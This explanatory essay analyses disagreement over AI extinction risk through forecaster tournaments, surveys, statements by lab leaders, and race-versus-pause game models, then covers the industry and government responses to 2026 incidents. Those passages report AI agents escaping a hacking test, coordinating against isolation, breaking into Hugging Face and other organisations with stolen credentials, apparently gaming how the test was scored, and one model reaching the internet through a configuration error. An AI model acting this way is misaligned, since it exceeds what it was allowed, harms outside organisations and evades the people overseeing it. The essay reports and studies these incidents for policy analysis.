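### Forecasters and the length of the disagreement

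Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions about world events, are much less worried. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists estimated risks to humanity. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median specialist put it at 3 per cent.

Individual answers varied widely. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an independent reanalysis, converts them into annual risks. Excluding participants who answered zero, its figures imply that one in twenty put the total risk by 2100 below about one in a million, and one in twenty put it above 37 per cent.

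The two groups' records so far don't show which to believe. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate. Both underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters by more. That counts slightly against the superforecasters' low estimates of the risk, although someone can misjudge how capable AI will become and still be right about how easily people will control it.

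The institute then tested whether argument would bring the two sides together. In April and May 2023 it ran an "adversarial collaboration", a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 22 participants formed two groups, one of specialists who were worried about AI and the other mostly of superforecasters who were not. They estimated the probability that AI would, by 2100, cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives median estimates of 20 per cent for the worried group and 0.12 per cent for the sceptics. After two months of reading and debate, neither group had moved far towards the other.

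In the running example, the worried specialist is in an assurance game and the sceptic is in a deadlock. For the sceptic to be in an assurance game too, catastrophe would have to be more than 800 times as bad as winning is good.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates of the risk by 2100. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point. The sceptics put little weight on long theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration of dangerous abilities would affect them. The worried specialists said they would relax somewhat if years of progress passed without such a demonstration.

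Otherwise, the worried specialists' estimates depended most on how alignment research went, while the sceptics' depended most on lethal technologies and on AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. An impressive alignment result might therefore reassure the worried specialists but have little effect on the sceptics' estimates.

This study is about as close as anyone has come to testing Aumann's result on people who disagree about AI. The participants knew one another's estimates and had time to explain them, but they started from very different assumptions. The sceptics reasoned from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the specialists from what has happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that the disagreement can't be caused by a lack of information, since the collaboration supplied so much. *Belief updating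 in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the journal version of the study, presents it as an exploration of the method's limits.

The groups' estimates were closer when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted this result, which suggests that much of the dispute is about timing. Timing matters a great deal in a race, because a government has little reason to give up a victory it expects within a few years to avoid a danger it thinks is centuries away.

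In July 2026, after the collaboration, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company. This was the kind of real demonstration that the sceptics had said would count, although it fell short of a system that copies itself and resists shutdown. Three months later the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33 per cent found it somewhat plausible, and 8 per cent not at all. The poll can't show whether the incident changed anybody's mind, because it had so few respondents and there is no earlier poll to compare it with.

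### Figures that look alike

Several well-known estimates of about 10 per cent concern different events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from late 2025. In a Delphi study, people revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing the group's answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing changed. With practical safeguards, five risks remained above 10 per cent.

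"Catastrophic" here could mean more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion. A country might suffer such a loss and still be glad to have won the race, so D would be far from −100. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cited this finding alongside the 10 per cent given by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, but Hinton's figure was for everyone dying, possibly within a decade.

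Estimates of the risk can depend as much on who is asked as on how the risk is defined. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the organisers asked the audience a version of the AI Impacts question. The mean answer was 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent among AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap to self-selection, the years between the surveys and changes in the question, including the added mention of "unimpeded" progress.

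### People inside the companies

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the developers sincerely think AI "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* notes that this was his personal view, not Anthropic's, and that he considered the risk from existing models low. He said researchers had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and were not clearly on track to find one.

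Others gave higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent but gave no timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports these figures. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, gave no number, but *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

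Irving and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who said at least 10 per cent, both appear in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade admits its sample is not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews show that some well-placed people are very worried, but not how common that worry is among their colleagues.

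Their explanations for staying or leaving resemble the arguments in the models. Nanda said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks. Coxon thought companies hesitated to slow down because rivals might carry on. Irving disagreed and told Reuters that companies exaggerate how far this is purely a coordination problem, because they could stop on their own. In the simple pause model, stopping alone would be a mistake even at 50 per cent, but it could make sense if an extra racer adds danger or if one company's stopping would influence the others.

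### The chief executives

AI company leaders rarely define the outcome precisely enough for their estimates to be used in a model. At an Axios event in September 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, a description that could include outcomes short of extinction. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, told the podcaster Joe Rogan in February 2025 that the chance of annihilation was 20 per cent. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has declined to give a number because it would imply false precision, though he told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that the chance was not zero and probably not negligible.

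Sam Altman of OpenAI signed a public statement in 2023 that said reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signing it implies only that a person thinks the risk is large enough to deserve attention. At a D of −1,000, a risk of 1 per cent could be large enough.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made a stronger claim in an essay published on 22 November 2026. In the passages quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he finds it "hard to imagine" people keeping control over fully unconstrained self-improvement by AI, or over a system a thousand times more capable than they are. Taken literally, that implies a high p for an unconstrained race. But he also strongly believes that a good future is possible if "the whole industry" departs from its "default path".

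Wang's position fits an assurance game. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* points out that Wang does not say whether Meta is on the default path. In a follow-up post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he wrote that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted all labs, including Meta's, to devote most of their computing power to customers rather than to AI that improves itself. Such a rule would make the race safer, but it would also help any company behind in self-improvement, so the proposal is weak evidence of how large Zuckerberg thinks the danger is.

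### Governments

American officials have talked more about winning the AI race than about losing control of AI. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The White House subtitled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", although the plan also acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier systems are poorly understood and called for research on controlling them. President Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins, which Rendall and colleagues quote, is about W and L, not p.

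Some members of Congress take the other side. On 22 November 2026, in response to Wang, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders cited Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Neither speaks for the administration, which would decide whether to negotiate a pause.

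Chinese official documents mention loss of control more openly. In September 2024, a Chinese cybersecurity standards committee published an AI safety framework that lists systems replicating themselves, seeking power and trying to seize control from people among the risks. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared safety to a car's brakes, saying nobody can accelerate with confidence without them. But the comparison implies that China wants to accelerate, and its government has aimed since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. Chinese officials also use the word "controllable" for technology that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers, so the word doesn't always refer to alignment.

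Leading Chinese scientists have been more specific. Andrew Yao, who won computing's highest award, and Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University joined Hinton and others in a 2024 *Science* article warning of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The three have influence in Beijing, but the article is not an official Chinese estimate of the risk.

None of these official statements gives a probability, so we can't tell which game either government thinks it is playing. An American official who put p at 1 per cent and one who put it at 20 per cent could both have made Vance's speech, since a worried official might still want to race against a rival who would not stop.

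### The games the figures imply

The table uses each estimate, unadjusted, as p, with W = 10 and L = −4, and shows the resulting game for three sizes of catastrophe. The last column applies when D = −100 and shows how confident a player must be that a rival will hold back before doing the same.

| Estimate | D = −10 | D = −100 | D = −1,000 | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic in the collaboration, 0.12% | Deadlock | Deadlock | Deadlock | Races regardless |
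| Median superforecaster, 2022, 0.38% | Deadlock | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Races regardless |
| Researcher at the 25th percentile, 2024, 1% | Deadlock | Deadlock | Assurance game, just | Races regardless |
| Median researcher, 2023, 5% | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Races regardless |
| Median researcher, 2024, 10% | Deadlock | Assurance game | Assurance game | 86% |
| Median worried specialist in the collaboration, and Musk, 20% | Deadlock | Assurance game | Assurance game | 32% |
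| Researcher at the 75th percentile, 2024, and Amodei, 25% | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Assurance game | 23% |
| Irving, about 50% | On the threshold | Assurance game | Assurance game | 7% |
| Williams, 70% | Assurance game | Assurance game | Assurance game | 3% |

If catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good, nearly everyone has reason to race, but if it is a hundred times as bad, anyone who puts the risk at 1 per cent or more would stop if the rival did. A commenter on Hanania's essay thought that a 2 per cent and a 17 per cent chance of extinction should lead to much the same policy. That is right when D, the payoff from catastrophe, is −1,000. When D is −100, someone who puts the risk at 2 per cent is in a deadlock and would turn down a treaty that someone who puts it at 17 per cent wants.

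### From a stated figure to p

The estimates in the table differ somewhat from the p of the models, which is the chance of catastrophe if developers race. Survey answers also cover futures in which governments intervene or nobody builds superintelligence. Another of Hanania's readers noted that some optimists may be counting on regulation to prevent the disaster. If a researcher sees a 60 per cent chance of a race and almost no danger otherwise, an overall estimate of 10 per cent implies a p of about 17 per cent. The confidence needed in a rival then falls from 86 to 41 per cent. Williams's 70 per cent is closer to the p of the models because he assumed no regulation and no slowdown.

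A researcher's estimate can also overstate the risk that a pause would remove. If 4 of the researcher's 10 percentage points come from dangers that would remain during a pause, such as misuse of existing systems, only 6 count towards the decision to pause, and the researcher is back in a prisoner's dilemma. Few forecasts isolate the danger added by faster progress, but Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* does so for smaller harms. Its experts expected cybercrime losses by 2031 to be about 52 per cent higher if AI progressed rapidly than if it progressed slowly. A similar pair of forecasts for loss of control would be much closer to the input that RAND's model of a slowdown requires.

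People may also choose their figures to influence their audience. Companies have reasons to hide a high estimate, but a warning can also make their products sound powerful. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers of the Palisade interviews to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Coxon gave up his job to make his warning, so it is harder to dismiss as marketing. But the people most willing to resign over a risk are also likely to have the highest estimates of it.

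Leaders who ask a chatbot for a neutral estimate of the risk will get a misleadingly firm answer. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of them answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. In 2023, the middle 90 per cent of AI researchers answered between 0 and 70 per cent. The models were probably echoing published polls, since 18 per cent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk warns that the models may convey a consensus that people don't share.

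More expensive models also gave higher estimates, from about 7 per cent for the cheapest to 13 per cent for the most expensive. In the running example, an official using a cheap model would get an estimate that makes the race a prisoner's dilemma, while one using an expensive model would get an estimate that makes it an assurance game.

Most of the people who have given figures don't decide whether to race. Suppose a minister thinks p is 2 per cent and a scientific adviser thinks it is 20 per cent. If the minister gives the adviser's estimate a third of the weight, p rises to 8 per cent, and the minister would still race even if the rival had stopped. The adviser's estimate would need about two-fifths of the weight before the minister would hold back even in that case, and a minister who also hears from a sceptic with an equally good record may give it much less.

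## What developers and governments did after the incidents of 2026

A minister whose advisers disagree about the risks of AI might wait for a real accident before deciding. Several accidents happened in 2026. An AI system breaking into another company's computers is evidence that AI is hard to control, which favours restraint, but also that it is powerful, which favours racing. The responses of developers and governments are therefore the closest thing yet to a test of the warning-shot idea.

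### The break-ins

In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

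Other developers then disclosed break-ins by their own models, which KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists by date. Anthropic searched 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that its Claude models had hacked three organisations. In August, Meta attributed a break-in by its Muse model to a configuration error that had given the model internet access during an outside firm's test. After an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, Google acknowledged on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May.

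Also in September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error during training and contacted an outside chatbot, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The research lab Transluce reported attempts to hack a Canadian government website. The attempts resembled earlier behaviour by OpenAI's agents, but Transluce could not confidently attribute them to the company.

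The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it was a serious warning, because an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could have caused a catastrophe. He thought such a group might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back

Between August and November, the two companies stopped or delayed some of their work five times.

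| Company and date | What it stopped | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its newest models | A little over two weeks | The Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests and some riskier training | Several weeks | To improve alignment and security |
| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | Until 1 October | A model in training had reached the internet |
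| OpenAI, September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinitely | Unauthorised behaviour in tests |
| Anthropic, November | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher standard of safety |

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had moved resources to safety work during its August pause. After the pause, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected users. When the September pause ended, OpenAI cut its models off from the internet during training. It never lifted the hold on GPT-6.1 Astra, but it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Exame, *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas*, 2026).

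Anthropic's November delay is the only one of the five that, according to the company, was not a response to an incident. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic led its nearest American rival by three months, the delay would use up almost half of that lead.

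The delay is small compared with the speed of development. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a year with six weeks of no progress would still bring about 1.8 times as much progress as the year before. The company delayed only the first stage of training for one model, and other work continued.

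Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors who want new models quickly.

### Calls to slow down together

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement warning that AI development might soon outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing all frontier AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

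Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan signed the statement. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it would help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Earlier, two developers who each put the risk at 20 per cent raced because each suspected the other was unworried. A public statement by senior people at rival companies could reduce that suspicion, although they signed as individuals and their employers promised nothing.

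Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to accepting such evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Amodei stressed that pacing development meant taking long enough to make each model safe, not halting it.

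Sam Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to slow down, and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis also supported a slower pace. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. By November, Mark Zuckerberg was backing a different rule, the limit on computing power for self-improving AI described earlier.

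Musk's version would let the race continue and would lengthen the gap between building a system and releasing it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer gap makes a truce harder to sustain. Exame, citing Axios, reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies. Anthropic told Axios that keeping them internal would not remove the risks.

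On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each capability threshold, starting with evidence that they could reliably monitor what the model was doing. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains that the thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI also published its progress on that measure, although rivals could learn from it.

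An agreed perplexity threshold might help developers cooperate, as the students in Magdeburg did when they knew exactly how many chips their group needed. But in that game, crossing the danger point guaranteed a loss. A developer that crossed the agreed threshold would face only whatever response its rivals or a government chose, and nobody knows whether the threshold would be close to the real danger.

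### Washington and Beijing refuse

Within three days of Amodei's essay, President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead in AI, "nothing else would matter". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes both. In the pause model's terms, Trump was claiming that p is low, and Bessent was claiming that L is very bad. A player who believes p is low sees no reason to negotiate, whatever it thinks about losing.

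The administration did accept some safeguards. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as a voluntary agreement under which the industry would police itself through internal controls and outside auditors. Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI. Amodei later said the accord recommended steps similar to his own proposal for evaluators. The US and China also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. These measures are compatible with a low p, because a government that sees no reason to slow down can still want to hear about accidents.

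China dismissed the call for a slowdown as a Cold War tactic, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. The state-run newspaper *Global Times*, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described the call as an attempt to curb China's development "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

Beijing had some grounds for that complaint, because Amodei wants to negotiate with China while keeping restrictions on the chips it can buy. Suppose China thinks it would have a 40 per cent chance of finishing first in an open race, but only 20 per cent under a slowdown that kept the chip controls, and that the slowdown would remove the danger. With the running example's payoffs, the slowdown is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 4 = −1.2 to China and the race is worth 1.6 − 101.6p, so China would prefer to race if it puts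 p below 2.8 per cent. If the slowdown left China's chances at 40 per cent, China would prefer it to the race at any level of risk. China's refusal could therefore reflect objections to the terms, and it is weak evidence that Chinese leaders think AI is safe.

A column in The New Indian Express makes a related criticism using Roussel and colleagues' model. It argues that Amodei assumes the laggard will race and tries to hold it back with chip controls, whereas in the model the laggard stops only once it thinks a catastrophe would be bad enough. The model's formulas support this. With the inputs used earlier, an evenly matched rival joins a pause once catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, but a laggard with a 12 per cent chance of winning joins only at 3.6 times. Chip controls that widen the gap therefore make China harder to persuade to pause. The column doesn't mention that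 they also make a Chinese race less dangerous, because a laggard that is far enough behind rarely wins.

### Whose beliefs moved

Amodei's change of mind is the best documented. He writes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He calls today's models an "endless gold mine of insight" and thinks another year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. He therefore changed his view of both the danger and what extra time would achieve. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress on safety makes it easier for firms to pace one another.

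The Hugging Face attack cannot explain all of this. Amodei lists it as his second reason, after the growing role of AI in building its own successors. The July statement also cites that growing role and doesn't mention the attack. Anthropic had also offered in June, before the attack, to slow down or temporarily pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

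Most of those who called for restraint in September had already expressed concern before the incidents. Altman had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, Musk had signed an open letter that year calling for a pause, and Amodei had put the chance of things going very badly at 25 per cent. Trump was not worried before or after the incidents. This is roughly the pattern in the earlier Bayesian example, in which one incident is enough to change a worried developer's game but an unworried developer needs three. The pattern would fit equally well if the incidents had changed nobody's estimate and only made it easier for worried people to say what they already thought. None of these leaders published a probability both before and after the incidents, so the record doesn't show which explanation is right.

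In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also rejects the common idea that building AI is like rolling dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster", because the risk depends on how carefully people build it. The simple pause model treats this probability, p, as fixed. The models in which teams choose a level of safety are closer to his view, and in them a company has reasons to slow down a little on its own.

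### What an offer to slow down reveals

Several companies' policies make their restraint depend on what rivals do. Anthropic's February policy dropped the company's promise to pause even if others did not. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. In its June offer, by contrast, Anthropic promises to be more cautious if others are.

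A sincere offer to slow down if others do rules out a deadlock. It doesn't distinguish an assurance game from a prisoner's dilemma, because players in both prefer a verified mutual pause to a mutual race.

Even a developer in a deadlock might make the offer if it was sure that nobody could accept. Anthropic risked little by making it, because its conditions were unlikely to be met. Several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same terms, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. Felstead adds that competition law might make such an agreement illegal.

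Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence of what it believes. In the pause model, a developer gains nothing by stopping alone against a rival that is certain to race, but it can gain from a short delay. Suppose a developer and its rival start level, each with a risk of 5 per cent, and a delay cuts the developer's chance of finishing first from 50 to 45 per cent. The developer still gains if the extra work cuts the risk from its own system from 5 to 3.6 per cent. A developer that puts the risk at 1 per cent would lose from the same delay even if it made its own system perfectly safe. Anthropic's six-week delay is therefore consistent with a developer that sees a moderate risk, and it doesn't require trust in rivals.

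They also don't show that the race is an assurance game. The 5 per cent developer in this example is in a prisoner's dilemma and would race even if its rival had stopped altogether. A clearer test would be whether a company held back after its rivals had, at a time when nobody could check, but nothing in the record of 2026 provides that test. OpenAI says it paused in September without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards (Infobae, *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia*, 2026).

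There is more evidence that companies copy one another. Within a day, Altman matched Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators. Amodei says such copying is central to what he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says the companies then become much more interested in them. If he is right, one company's restraint can change what its rivals do, giving it a reason to act first that the simple model leaves out. But admitting evaluators is a smaller sacrifice than slowing down, and no rival had matched Anthropic's six-week delay by the beginning of December.

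Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In the pause model, this promise is consistent with the February policy, though the two seem to conflict. A developer convinced that disaster was nearly certain would lose almost nothing by stopping, even if its rival raced on, so the promise is little guide to what Anthropic would do if it put the chance of disaster at 20 or 30 per cent.

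### Legal, commercial and security motives

Legal and commercial risks are enough to explain OpenAI's August and September pauses, without any belief in catastrophe. A company whose product keeps attacking strangers' computers risks lawsuits, lost customers and the attention of regulators. These are mostly private risks, which a developer will guard against whatever its rivals do.

Security could also explain part of Anthropic's delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the time was primarily for improving the model's alignment and protecting its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Anthropic also fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. A company that feared only theft by a rival would do much of the same work.

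The evidence on whether delays harm developers commercially is mixed. OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record, and its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. One day's share price can't show why investors were buying, but the rise suggests that they did not regard a six-week delay as a serious loss. A reputation for caution may also attract customers and staff, as Amodei's account of recruiting implies.

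Competition law affects how companies slow down. Felstead explains that American courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever its purpose. A company that pauses by itself faces little legal risk because it has made no agreement. Companies that sign a formal pact with verification and penalties face much more, because the features that make the pact work also prove that an agreement exists. The Supreme Court once rejected engineers' claim that competitive bidding endangered public safety, so a court might not accept AI safety as a defence.

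Amodei wants waivers from these laws. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Altman replied that companies could begin without waiting for an exemption or new legislation. Felstead thinks the simplest answer would be a law requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Meanwhile, the legal risk gives even a company that wants a joint pause a reason to slow down alone and call for legislation, which is roughly what both companies did.

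### Faulty engineering, protected incumbents or a real warning

Sceptics can point out that many of the break-ins began with ordinary mistakes. The models were taking hacking tests, and a configuration error had given Meta's model a route to the internet. In one of Google's cases the model guessed passwords, and in the other two it found them in a public repository. OpenAI has since built a system that can halt any research task within 35 seconds, and trains its models offline. On this reading, companies ran dangerous tests carelessly, better engineering would fix that without any slowdown, and the incidents should hardly change anyone's estimate of how hard alignment is.

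Others suspect the companies' motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the danger worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf argues that the industry should not be left to regulate itself even if Amodei is sincere. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Fudenberg and Koh note similar warnings that government intervention could mainly protect the incumbents' profits.

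That suspicion is more justified for some rules than for others. Audits, risk assessments and resident evaluators cost a small company proportionately more than a large one, so they could protect the leaders. A cap on frontier capability holds back the leaders first and lets others catch up. Amodei's proposed legislation contains both kinds of rule. The suspicion would be more justified if a company supported the audits but quietly dropped its support for the cap.

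The alarmed interpretation of the incidents starts with what the agents did after they escaped. According to KTVU, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face with stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability in its servers. A tester's mistake would not explain that, or why hundreds of agents joined an attack on a company that had nothing to do with their task. Several developers saw similar but less severe behaviour, which makes it harder to blame one careless team. However, these developers use similar training methods and tests, so the same avoidable mistake could have spread among them.

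OpenAI's September incident supports the alarmed side, because it happened after the company had paused to strengthen its controls. The sceptics could reply that the monitoring worked, since a second model detected the breach and the harm was slight. More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the companies' unreleased models were more capable than earlier ones and, in internal tests, harder to control. If better engineering were solving the problem, newer models should have been getting easier to control. But these are anonymous accounts of tests that outsiders can't examine, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1. Either it had fixed the problem quickly, as the sceptics would expect, or it had decided that it could not delay any longer.

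## Past rivals who came to share a view of a common danger, or failed to

In 2026, developers and governments argued over incidents that most of them could not examine for themselves. Earlier rivals also had to judge dangers that might have ruined everyone, and historians now know a good deal about what those rivals believed. The four cases below cover what each side thought at first, who produced the evidence, whether the other side accepted it, and whether anyone acted differently because of it.

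### Could an atomic bomb set fire to the air?

At a meeting in Berkeley, California, in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The energy released would heat more air and cause more fusion, perhaps until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory that built the American bomb, took a train to tell his superior, Arthur Compton.

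The Americans believed they were racing Germany. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Walker finds it hard to imagine the US government spending so much on a bomb without credible reports of a German project. Yet the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton for a 1959 article, quoted him as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending human life. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

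By the pause model's formula, someone who would stop at Compton's limit of three in a million thinks disaster is about 330,000 times as bad as success is good. In the running example, the ratio is ten. The median AI researcher's estimate in 2024 was 10 per cent, about 33,000 times Compton's limit.

But the limit may never have existed. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* casts doubt on how much of the interview took place, because many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, denied that anyone had calculated such odds. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote in a reply reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Horgan's (2023) *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* reports Bethe's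 account that his own calculation soon persuaded Teller and Oppenheimer, but that Compton never saw it and went on worrying.

The calculation compares how fast fusion heats the air with how fast electrons in the hot air lose energy as radiation, most of which escapes. The fire can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation removes it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so when Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the problem in 1946, they deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure. Even then, the losses always exceeded the gains. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan reproduces, says the losses were about 1.6 times the gains at the worst temperature, which no planned bomb could come near. The three physicists still wanted more work done because they had so little experimental evidence.

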